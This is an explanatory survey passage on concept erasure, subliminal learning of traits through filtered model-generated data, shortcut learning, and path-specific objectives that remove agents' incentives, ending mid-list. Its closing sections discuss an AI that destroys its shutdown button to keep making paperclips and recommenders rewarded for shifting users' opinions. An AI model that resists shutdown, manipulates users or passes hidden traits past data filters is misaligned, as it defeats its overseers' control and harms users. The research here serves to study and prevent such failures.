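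Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the new network's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model couldn't learn the main task. Fooling the adversary doesn't guarantee that other networks will fail to recover the variable. Elazar and Goldberg recommended checking the result with a separately trained network, preferably on new data.

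### Removing one direction at a time

A linear classifier predicts an attribute from a weighted sum, w·x, of the numbers in a representation x. An engineer can make that classifier useless by replacing every x with x − (w·x)w/‖w‖², which removes the component along w and makes the weighted sum zero for every input. Other directions may still predict the attribute, so the engineer trains a new classifier on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection.

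Ravfogel and colleagues used repeated projection to try to remove gender information from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Before the projections, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the 7,500 most male-associated words from the 7,500 most female-associated ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a neural network with a single hidden layer still got 85.0% on the same vectors. The researchers had expected this because the procedure targets only linear classifiers.

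### The LEACE theorem

An attribute Z is linearly erased from a representation X when no linear predictor b + w·X achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that this happens if and only if X has the same mean in every group defined by Z. The theorem applies to convex losses, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

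Equal group means are enough to prevent a linear predictor from beating a constant one. When a loss is convex, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, b + w·E[X|Z]. If the group means are equal, this average prediction is the same constant for every group, so always predicting that constant does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term in the direction of the difference to a constant predictor lowers the cross-entropy.

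Linear erasure therefore only has to make the means equal. For an attribute with two values, let δ be the difference between the group means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of X, assumed invertible. The LEACE formula then replaces each x with

x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how much more x resembles one group than the other, and its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups. Subtracting the fraction times δ from x therefore makes the group means equal. Of all the linear edits that do this, this one makes the smallest mean squared change to the representation.

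LEACE removes only one direction for a two-valued attribute, which makes it much less destructive than iterative projection. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left the categories predictable at better than chance.

### Four points that defeat linear erasure

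Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each either 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the attribute is A = x₁·x₂. The group with A = 1 consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the group with A = −1 consists of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so δ is zero and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying x₁ and x₂ still recovers A perfectly, and a small neural network can learn to do this.

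The example also shows why the theorem has to specify convex losses. The rule "guess A = 1 only if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" applies a threshold to a linear score, and it is right for three of the four points. A constant guess is right for two. Logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would do no better than a constant guess on these points, but a direct search for the most accurate threshold would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the ranking measure used in the X-ray studies. Even when the two groups have equal means, a linear score can rank them better than chance.

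### Subgroups and retraining

LEACE equalizes the means over a whole dataset, but they can still differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unpredictable across all the people in a dataset but still predictable among the nurses. They addressed this by training each round's classifier on members of a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise considers a constraint that applies separately within each class of the main task.

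Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then no longer predict gender better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier correctly identified members of a profession at different rates for men and women, and erasure reduced this difference, averaged over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

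The refitted classifier was linear, so it got around the erasure without using products like x₁·x₂. The residual effect accounts for 0.084 of the final difference and rerouting accounts for 0.074. A test of the original classifier would have missed the rerouting.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but they seem to rely on information that linear classifiers can read. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase linearly readable part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, fitting the erasure for each layer after editing the earlier ones. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. LLaMA had not been trained with the erasure in place, and Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network that had would "circumvent" it by encoding the attribute in completely nonlinear ways.

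### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

A nonlinear probe can use any function of a representation, so stopping every nonlinear probe requires the representation to be statistically independent of the attribute. Recent methods measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. For a rich enough family of functions, HSIC is zero only when the two are independent, so it would detect the product in the four-point example.

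In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of encoders that gradually lower HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the representation and the attribute being erased, while trying to preserve other information. In their main comparisons, the best earlier methods left the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. After erasure with Obliviator, several kinds of nonlinear probe predicted it with only about chance accuracy.

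*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduces the loss of other information with a different design. An encoder produces an erased representation, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from that representation and the attribute's true value. The encoder therefore doesn't need to preserve the attribute, and a penalty on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, discourages it from doing so.

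On the BERT biographies, always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. Simai and colleagues lowered gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, while profession accuracy fell from about 80.5% to 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was only about 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Simai and colleagues' loss of six or seven points is still several times LEACE's, but their method protects against a much wider class of probes.

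Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence would together stop every probe while preserving all other information. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of the attribute. Biographies don't satisfy this assumption because some professions employ many more women than others. Erasing gender completely must therefore also remove some information about profession. It is less clear how much of the measured loss is unavoidable. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss when they used profession labels and representations from the newer model DeepSeek, and concluded that the loss depends partly on how each model entangles gender and profession.

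The proof also doesn't establish that training reaches independence, and the experiments suggest that it falls slightly short. In one of the tweet datasets, where chance was about 50%, a neural network predicted race from the erased representations with 52.9% accuracy, but a nearest-neighbor method, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%. Simai and colleagues also ran a statistical test of independence on 20 separate samples. With 1,000 tweets in each sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20. A lender with millions of records might therefore find and use information that a smaller audit missed.

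The data used to fit the eraser matters too. Akbari and colleagues skewed a sample so that 80% of the happy tweets, but only 20% of the sad ones, were in African-American English. As they increased the skew, erasing race reduced accuracy on the main task by more.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that reliably blocking all nonlinear probes without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the data could contain the attribute in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the general problem largely open. The 2026 methods are considerably better, but they have been shown to work well only against the probes their developers tried.

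### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a trait out of a model by removing it from the training data. This is increasingly important because they often train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output that contains no visible trace of it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design:

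1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about wolves.
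4. They ask the student in many different ways what its favorite animal is.

In experiments with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% before fine-tuning to as much as 50.4% afterward with Qwen's default prompt.

The filter leaves only examples made of numbers, but the teacher's preference changes which numbers it tends to choose. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether number frequencies alone could transmit a preference. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In small Pythia models, the random sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order or context of the numbers probably matters more there.

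A student that copies a teacher's number frequencies can also come to prefer wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that this happens because the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, which shifts both its choice of numbers and its answers about animals. A student with the same starting weights can imitate the numbers by learning a similar vector, and it picks up the preference as a result. The signal also seems highly redundant. In an experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students matched a random subset of the coordinates of the teacher's hidden state, and the transfer largely disappeared only when that subset was a single coordinate.

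This explanation fits the finding that transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Tang and colleagues varied what the Pythia teachers and students had in common and compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They found some transfer even without a shared base, which Cloud and colleagues had thought was necessary.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
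|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. A developer who uses a different base model for the student can therefore expect much less transfer, though some may remain. The largest gain in the bottom row was 61.1 percentage points.

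Limiting how far fine-tuning can change the student can make the transfer stronger, so it is not a reliable safeguard. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights were all free to change named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student limited to a rank-1 adapter, which allows only a very small adjustment. Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of such adapters (LoRA). That conclusion now looks too strong, because Feng and colleagues also increased transfer with ordinary penalties on weight changes and with more data, and Tang and colleagues observed it without adapters.

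Subliminal learning is still an unreliable way to transmit traits. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. Transfer can also depend on the prompt. The students that answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time did so under the system prompt used in their fine-tuning. Without that prompt, they gave that answer at most about 13% of the time, so a developer testing without it could easily have concluded that the filter had worked.

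## Blocking some proxies and leaving others

Developers rarely know every proxy in a dataset, so most blocks deal with only some of them. Researchers have studied the consequences mainly in image classifiers, where the proxies are *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in training but stop predicting it when conditions change. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces some shortcuts to the world itself. For example, photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a classifier can learn to look at the background instead of the bird. Other shortcuts come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The share of relevant shortcuts that a block deals with is its *coverage*. Coverage is partial if a developer trains the classifier to ignore backgrounds but overlooks the signature.

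### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They studied it with UrbanCars, a dataset they built with two known shortcuts. The model has to classify the car in each image as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The shortcuts are the background, which is urban or country, and an object added to the right of the car, such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both were misleading in only 0.25% of images. In the test images, neither was related to the car's type.

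With ordinary training, the model was right 97.6% of the time on images mixed in the same proportions as the training set. It did far worse on images where both cues were misleading. Li and colleagues then tried methods that use extra labels for the shortcuts in each training image. One, GroupDRO, groups the images by these labels and gives more weight to the group the model currently handles worst. If the labels describe only backgrounds, the method can't correct for objects.

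| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop when background misleads | Drop when object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for backgrounds more than doubled the drop for misleading objects, and correcting for objects doubled the drop for misleading backgrounds. The three other label-based methods showed the same pattern. In the most extreme case, correcting for objects increased the drop for misleading backgrounds to 60.2 percentage points.

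Li and colleagues interpreted these increases as greater reliance on the other shortcut. The last column doesn't fit that interpretation well, because the drop for images with two misleading cues became smaller in all eight experiments that used only one kind of label. If the model had simply shifted its reliance from one cue to the other, those images should have stayed about as hard as before.

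Some methods try to infer the shortcut labels from the model's early mistakes. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. But networks learn different shortcuts at different times, so the result depends on how long the first model trains. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When the first model had one pass, Just Train Twice reduced the drop for backgrounds to 8.1 points but increased the drop for objects to 13.3. With two passes, the drop for backgrounds rose to 23.3 points and the drop for objects fell to 5.3.

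Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation images of cartons do. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The network began labeling other objects, such as a pencil sharpener, as cartons.

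The evidence that blocking one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures reduced the network's reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Measured reliance on backgrounds rose only from 5.19 to 5.66 points.

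Li and colleagues proposed a Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each with a different kind of edited image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new image contains and weights the answers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But the developer still has to name the shortcuts in advance. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, listed how coexisting shortcuts influence one another as a topic for future research. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, also described the effects of their interaction as unknown.

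### How a partial block can do harm

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) provides a theory of when this happens. In its simplified model, an input contains a core feature, which the designer wants the classifier to use, and several shortcuts. Each feature points to one of two labels, and the features are independent once the true label is known. If a feature points to the right label with probability p, its *salience* is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a coin toss and grows as the feature becomes more reliable. Because independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, logistic regression with unlimited data weights each feature by exactly its salience.

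To cover a shortcut, the developer edits every training input so that the shortcut is random, for example by pasting each bird onto a randomly chosen background. The shortcut no longer helps to predict the label, so its weight falls to zero. Alavi then sorts test inputs into groups according to which shortcuts are *flipped*, meaning that they point to the wrong label. The core points to the right label in all of these groups. The classifier's margin on a group is

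M = core salience + aligned uncovered saliences − flipped uncovered saliences,

where an aligned shortcut is one that points to the right label. The classifier gets the group right exactly when M is positive.

Suppose the core is right with probability 0.8, shortcut 1 with probability 0.75 and shortcut 2 with probability 0.9. Their saliences are 1.39, 1.10 and 2.20. The table gives the margin for each group.

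| Flipped shortcuts | Nothing covered | Shortcut 1 covered | Shortcut 2 covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Shortcut 1 | 2.48 | 3.58 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Shortcut 2 | 0.29 | −0.81 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Both | −1.91 | −0.81 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Covering shortcut 1 turns the group with shortcut 2 flipped from right (0.29) to wrong (−0.81). Before the block, the core and shortcut 1 together outweighed shortcut 2, but the core alone does not. Shortcut 2 counts for 2.20 both before and after, so the block causes no rerouting, and the harm comes entirely from losing shortcut 1, which happened to offset shortcut 2.

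The same formula shows why the lowest margin never falls as coverage grows. That margin always belongs to inputs on which every uncovered shortcut is flipped, and it equals the core salience minus the sum of all uncovered saliences. Covering another shortcut removes a term from that sum, so the lowest margin rises. But any group in which that shortcut was aligned loses a positive term, so its margin falls. Both happen when the developer covers shortcut 1, which raises the lowest margin from −1.91 to −0.81 but leaves the classifier wrong on two groups instead of one.

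A developer who chose which shortcut to cover by ordinary test accuracy would choose the wrong one here. With nothing covered, the classifier follows the majority of the three features and is right on 91.5% of inputs that resemble the training data. If the developer covers shortcut 1, the classifier always follows shortcut 2 and is right on 90% of them. If the developer covers shortcut 2, the classifier always follows the core and is right on only 80%, but it no longer fails when a shortcut flips.

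The weight on shortcut 2 stays constant because Alavi's shortcuts don't overlap in the information they provide about the label. In the lending example, race overlaps with its proxies, so deleting it increased their weight. The same would happen if a website specialized in seaside photographs and added its own watermark to them, since the watermark and the background would partly duplicate each other. Logistic regression would give each less weight because they overlap, and covering one would raise the weight on the other. This rerouting could then add to the effect of the lost support.

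The theory also suggests a risk in correcting reward models, which predict the answers that people prefer and which developers use to train chatbots. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so a developer may want to remove the effect of length. Suppose correctness, length and formatting have the same saliences as the core, shortcut 1 and shortcut 2, and the model scores two answers, a long, plain one that is correct and a short, neatly formatted one that is incorrect. Before the correction for length, the correct answer scores 0.29 higher. After it, the incorrect answer scores 0.81 higher. In this invented case, correcting for formatting alone would have worked better.

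### How much coverage is enough

The model gets every group right when the core salience exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Alavi shows that covering the most salient shortcuts first meets this condition with the fewest covered. In the example, covering shortcut 2 is enough, because the core salience of 1.39 exceeds the remaining 1.10.

The condition is hard to apply because the sum includes shortcuts that nobody has noticed, and these can matter even if each one is weak. A feature that points to the right label 55% of the time has a salience of only 0.20, but seven such features add up to 1.40, slightly more than the core. All seven would have to flip on the same input to outweigh the core. This would be rare if they varied independently, but a common cause, such as moving a medical model to a new hospital, could flip them together.

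A block that covers the right shortcut can also fail if the developer edits only some of the training inputs. When the developer randomizes shortcut 2 in half of them, that shortcut still matches the label 70% of the time and keeps a salience of 0.85. The model then still misclassifies the group with both shortcuts flipped, with a margin of −0.56. In Alavi's simulations of the simplified model, editing half of the inputs also weakened the side effects, producing only 35% of the group failures that the theory predicts for full editing.

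The edits may be faulty. Developers increasingly use generative models to make edits and other models to check them. The checker may accept an edit that has changed the bird as well as the background, while the image keeps its old label. Alavi calls this a *false accept*. If a share δ of the accepted edits reverse the core, its reliability in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6δ. When only shortcut 2 is covered, the core has to stay more reliable than shortcut 1, which is right 75% of the time, so the limit on the false-accept rate is 8.3%. When both shortcuts are covered, the core only has to be right more than half the time, and the limit rises to 50%. Covering more shortcuts than the minimum therefore gives more protection against bad edits.

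Unusually clean training data can make this problem worse. Suppose the core and all the uncovered shortcuts are always right in training, and the model trains until it fits every example. The core then contradicts the label of a false accept, so the model can fit that example only by relying on other features. In one simulation, a single false accept among 1,000 training points reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this.

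### Tests on neural networks

The theory describes logistic regression and may not hold for neural networks, so Alavi tested it on image classifiers. The first test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. Alavi trained networks with all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts, then tested each network on all 16 combinations of flipped shortcuts.

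With no shortcuts covered, the networks were right on 99.2% of ordinary test images and 0.0% of images in the worst group. The table shows how accuracy on the worst group changed as Alavi covered more shortcuts.

| Shortcuts covered | Average accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

Covering three of the four shortcuts had very little effect because each shortcut influenced the networks more than the animal did. When all four were covered, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 73.0%, about what the networks could achieve from the animals alone.

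The side effects were also large. When Alavi covered a shortcut that pointed to the right label and left a flipped shortcut uncovered, accuracy on that group fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the direction the theory predicts. The theory was wrong about groups whose flipped shortcuts were all covered. It predicted that further coverage would not affect them, but they lost 8.5 points on average. Most of this loss came from covering the last shortcut, because the networks often misidentified the animal and the shortcuts had been correcting those errors.

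A second experiment added four more shortcuts, and Alavi covered only the original four. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the uncovered shortcuts were flipped. It was 100.0% on groups where only the covered shortcuts were flipped, and 99.2% on ordinary images. A developer who tested the network only on ordinary images and the covered shortcuts would have seen almost no errors.

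The third experiment used real photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it could recognize birds much better than the first networks could recognize cats and dogs.

| Covered | Background flipped | Watermark flipped | Worst group |
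|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Partial coverage is much more useful here than in the experiment with cats and dogs. Covering only the background lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on images with a flipped watermark but raises it by about 27 points on the worst group. It also leaves the network vulnerable to bad edits. When Alavi made 5% of the edits false accepts, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% with only the background covered, compared with a fall from 98.2% to 96.8% with both covered.

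The experiments suggest that lost support is a major cause of the Whac-A-Mole effect. In the test with four shortcuts, Alavi measured how much each shortcut affected the network's output on each image, then subtracted this effect to predict how covering that shortcut would change accuracy. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.85. The predictions were based on the assumption that the retrained network would use the remaining shortcuts as before, so a strong shift toward those shortcuts would have made the predictions less accurate.

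Some rerouting also occurred. In one of the five runs with four shortcuts, the original network almost ignored the stripes, and randomizing them changed its output by an average of 0.08. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, the same edit changed the output by 2.97. The results for the photographs are harder to interpret. After Alavi covered the watermark, the network's response to the background rose from 4.4 to 5.0, but its response to the bird also rose, from 9.3 to 11.2. Some of the apparent increase in reliance on the background may therefore just reflect larger outputs overall.

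On UrbanCars, covering both shortcuts removed nearly all of the effect Li and colleagues had found. In Alavi's experiments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.0% with ordinary training to 94.1%, and no type of misleading cue lowered accuracy by more than 2.1 points. Alavi could edit these images exactly because the car, background and object were separate layers. When a generative model made the edits, accuracy on the worst group averaged only 72.0%. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but across the car and bird datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type, so a developer who counted backgrounds as covered would have overestimated the coverage.

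Language models showed a milder version of the problem. Alavi trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. In one series of experiments, an algorithm added one kind of rewritten sentence at a time to the training data. The first kind lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, and accuracy reached 62.3% only after the algorithm had added up to six kinds. Training on all twelve kinds from the start gave 64.7%. When edits are easy to make and reliable, covering every plausible shortcut at once may be better than fixing them one by one.

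### Penalizing features that might be shortcuts

Another approach, a form of regularization, is to penalize the weight on every feature that the developer doesn't know to be legitimate. This seems to avoid the need for a complete list of shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines when it works. The paper divides the inputs into known concepts, which the developer knows to be causes of the outcome; unknown concepts, which are causes the developer hasn't identified; and shortcuts. The developer can't tell unknown concepts from shortcuts, so the standard penalties treat them alike.

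In experiments with artificial data, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. The model could get the same information from the known concepts with little or no penalty, so it stopped using the shortcut. When the shortcut was correlated with unknown concepts, the standard penalties made the model more dependent on it.

The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, can favor a shortcut because it favors using few features. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent unknown concepts, each with variance 1. Using both concepts requires two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2. A shortcut equal to their sum, rescaled to have variance 1, can make the same predictions with a single weight of 1.41, so the L1 penalty selects the shortcut because its penalty is lower.

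The L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, fails because it spreads weight across correlated features. This can make a model rely on a shortcut it would otherwise ignore. Suppose the outcome equals one unknown concept, and a shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with that concept. With unlimited data and no penalty, the model gives the concept a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. An L2 penalty with strength 0.1 changes these weights to 0.725 and 0.225.

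This example contradicts a proposition by Hong and colleagues that an L2 penalty never increases the size of a shortcut's weight. They prove that certain combinations of weights shrink, which doesn't imply that each weight shrinks. In their own experiment, L2 also increased the model's dependence on the shortcut.

Only one method, causal effect regularization, succeeded in all three of Hong and colleagues' artificial settings with a linear model. It penalizes each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the outcome, so a feature with almost no estimated effect gets a very large penalty. But the researchers set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which gave the method information that a developer facing unknown shortcuts would lack. They acknowledge that inaccurate estimates can lead a model to rely on shortcuts.

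Results on more realistic data depended on how the features were related. In a task with colored images of handwritten digits, a suitable penalty greatly reduced the model's reliance on color. In a task that compared pairs of sentences, the shortcut was negation words, and penalties strong enough to suppress it also made the model's predictions worse. Penalties were less effective in a small neural network than in a linear model, even when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. Regularization can help when a developer has already identified most of the legitimate causes, but the developer still has to find out which features are shortcuts.

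## Removing an agent's incentive to use a path

Deleting inputs or erasing information limits what a decision can be based on. But when a recommender polarizes its users, the harm comes from the effects of its decisions, so its operator may instead change the objective so that it no longer rewards shifting users' opinions.

### Ignoring what happens through a button

Chris Olah proposed an early version of this idea, and Jessica Taylor helped formalize it. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016), an AI's action A affects both an outcome C and another variable B, such as whether anyone presses the AI's shutdown button. The AI should choose A to maximize the utility U(C) while ignoring any effect that A has through B.

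The rule splits the action into two copies. One copy, A, comes from a distribution d and determines only B. The other copy, A′, comes from a distribution d′ and determines everything else. The score is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d, meaning the AI can't improve its score by acting differently while the chance of a button press stays the same.

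The post applies the rule to an AI with four possible actions. The AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody presses the button, but if somebody does, it gets the most utility by shutting down.

| Action | Does anyone press the button? | Utility with button unpressed | Utility with button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
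| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximizer destroys the button because that gives it an actual utility of 9, while no other action gives it more than 5. Under Taylor and Olah's rule, if p is the probability of a button press, shutting down scores 10p, pressing the button scores 5p, making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − p), and destroying the button scores 9(1 − p). The AI has no reason to tamper with the button, because pressing it scores less than shutting down and destroying it scores less than making ten paperclips.

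No single action satisfies the rule, though. If the AI always shuts down, p is 0 and it should make paperclips instead. If it always makes paperclips, p is 1 and it should shut down. The only solution is to do each half the time, which makes p one half. The AI's score is then 5, but its actual utility is always 0, because it shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when somebody will.

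A comment on the post describes a related weakness. Suppose a coin flip determines whether someone presses the button, and the AI sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 3 if someone presses the button, and a staple is worth 2 if nobody does. The AI would earn 2.5 on average if it chose based on the coin. But the rule treats the button press as independent of what the AI has seen, so the AI always makes paperclips and earns an average of 1.5. An AI that follows this rule would also ignore signs that people were about to shut it down.

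A reply, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests letting a fixed default distribution over actions determine B. This avoids the search for a self-consistent mixture, but the default may be unrealistic. If nobody would press the button under the default, the AI is confident that nobody will press it and doesn't check.

The reply's formula has a loophole, noted in a later comment. An AI could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. It would then have won in every case where the button isn't pressed. This works because the formula *conditions* on the button's state. Intervening to set the button, as in Taylor and Olah's rule, would not change the lottery's odds.

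### When an agent has an incentive to control a variable

A designer has to find an incentive before removing it. *Causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and utility, can help find it. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Every node except the decisions has a fixed function. The agent's policy sets the functions for its decisions, and the analysis assumes that this policy maximizes expected total utility.

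An agent may benefit from a variable that it can't affect. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather, but his sprinkler doesn't affect it. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable only if it can influence that variable and doing so affects its utility.

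The formal definition uses the same device as Taylor and Olah's rule. It splits the decision into one copy that acts only through the variable X and another that acts in every other way. If changing the copy that acts through X would change the agent's expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control X. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

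E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa],

where pa is what the agent observes and U_{X_d} is its utility when X takes the value that some decision d would have given it.

By the graphical test, a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, the decision can't affect utility through X, whatever functions relate the variables. With one, the incentive is possible but not certain. Some sets of functions create it, for example those in which every variable on the path copies the one before it. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is.

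In the recommender's diagram, the user's opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks. Everitt and colleagues cut the path by rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, which come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The recommender still has an incentive to control predicted clicks, so it selects interesting posts, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward.

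This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If its training data reflect opinions that earlier posts have changed, its predictions will again include the effect of those changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

The test can also miss incentives when other parts of a system adapt. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common design in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The score comes from the critic, not from the action's effects on the world, so the single-agent test finds no incentive to control the world. But the critic learns to predict actual rewards, so the actor ends up behaving as if it had that incentive. An operator who keeps retraining the click model on current users may similarly recreate the original incentive.

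### How path-specific objectives work

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops these ideas into a general training method for *delicate state*, meaning parts of the environment that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Such a reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of political opinions, or a designer may have a ranking in mind but be unable to describe it precisely. If the delicate state is the computer that calculates the reward, the agent could alter it so that it no longer punishes the alteration. Rewarding a trading agent for moving a market price may also amount to illegal market manipulation.

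A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted paths. The designer follows four steps:

1. Divide the state into a delicate part Z and a robust part S. For a recommender, Z might be users' preferences and S their loyalty to the site.
2. Choose a default action, or a default policy for a longer period.
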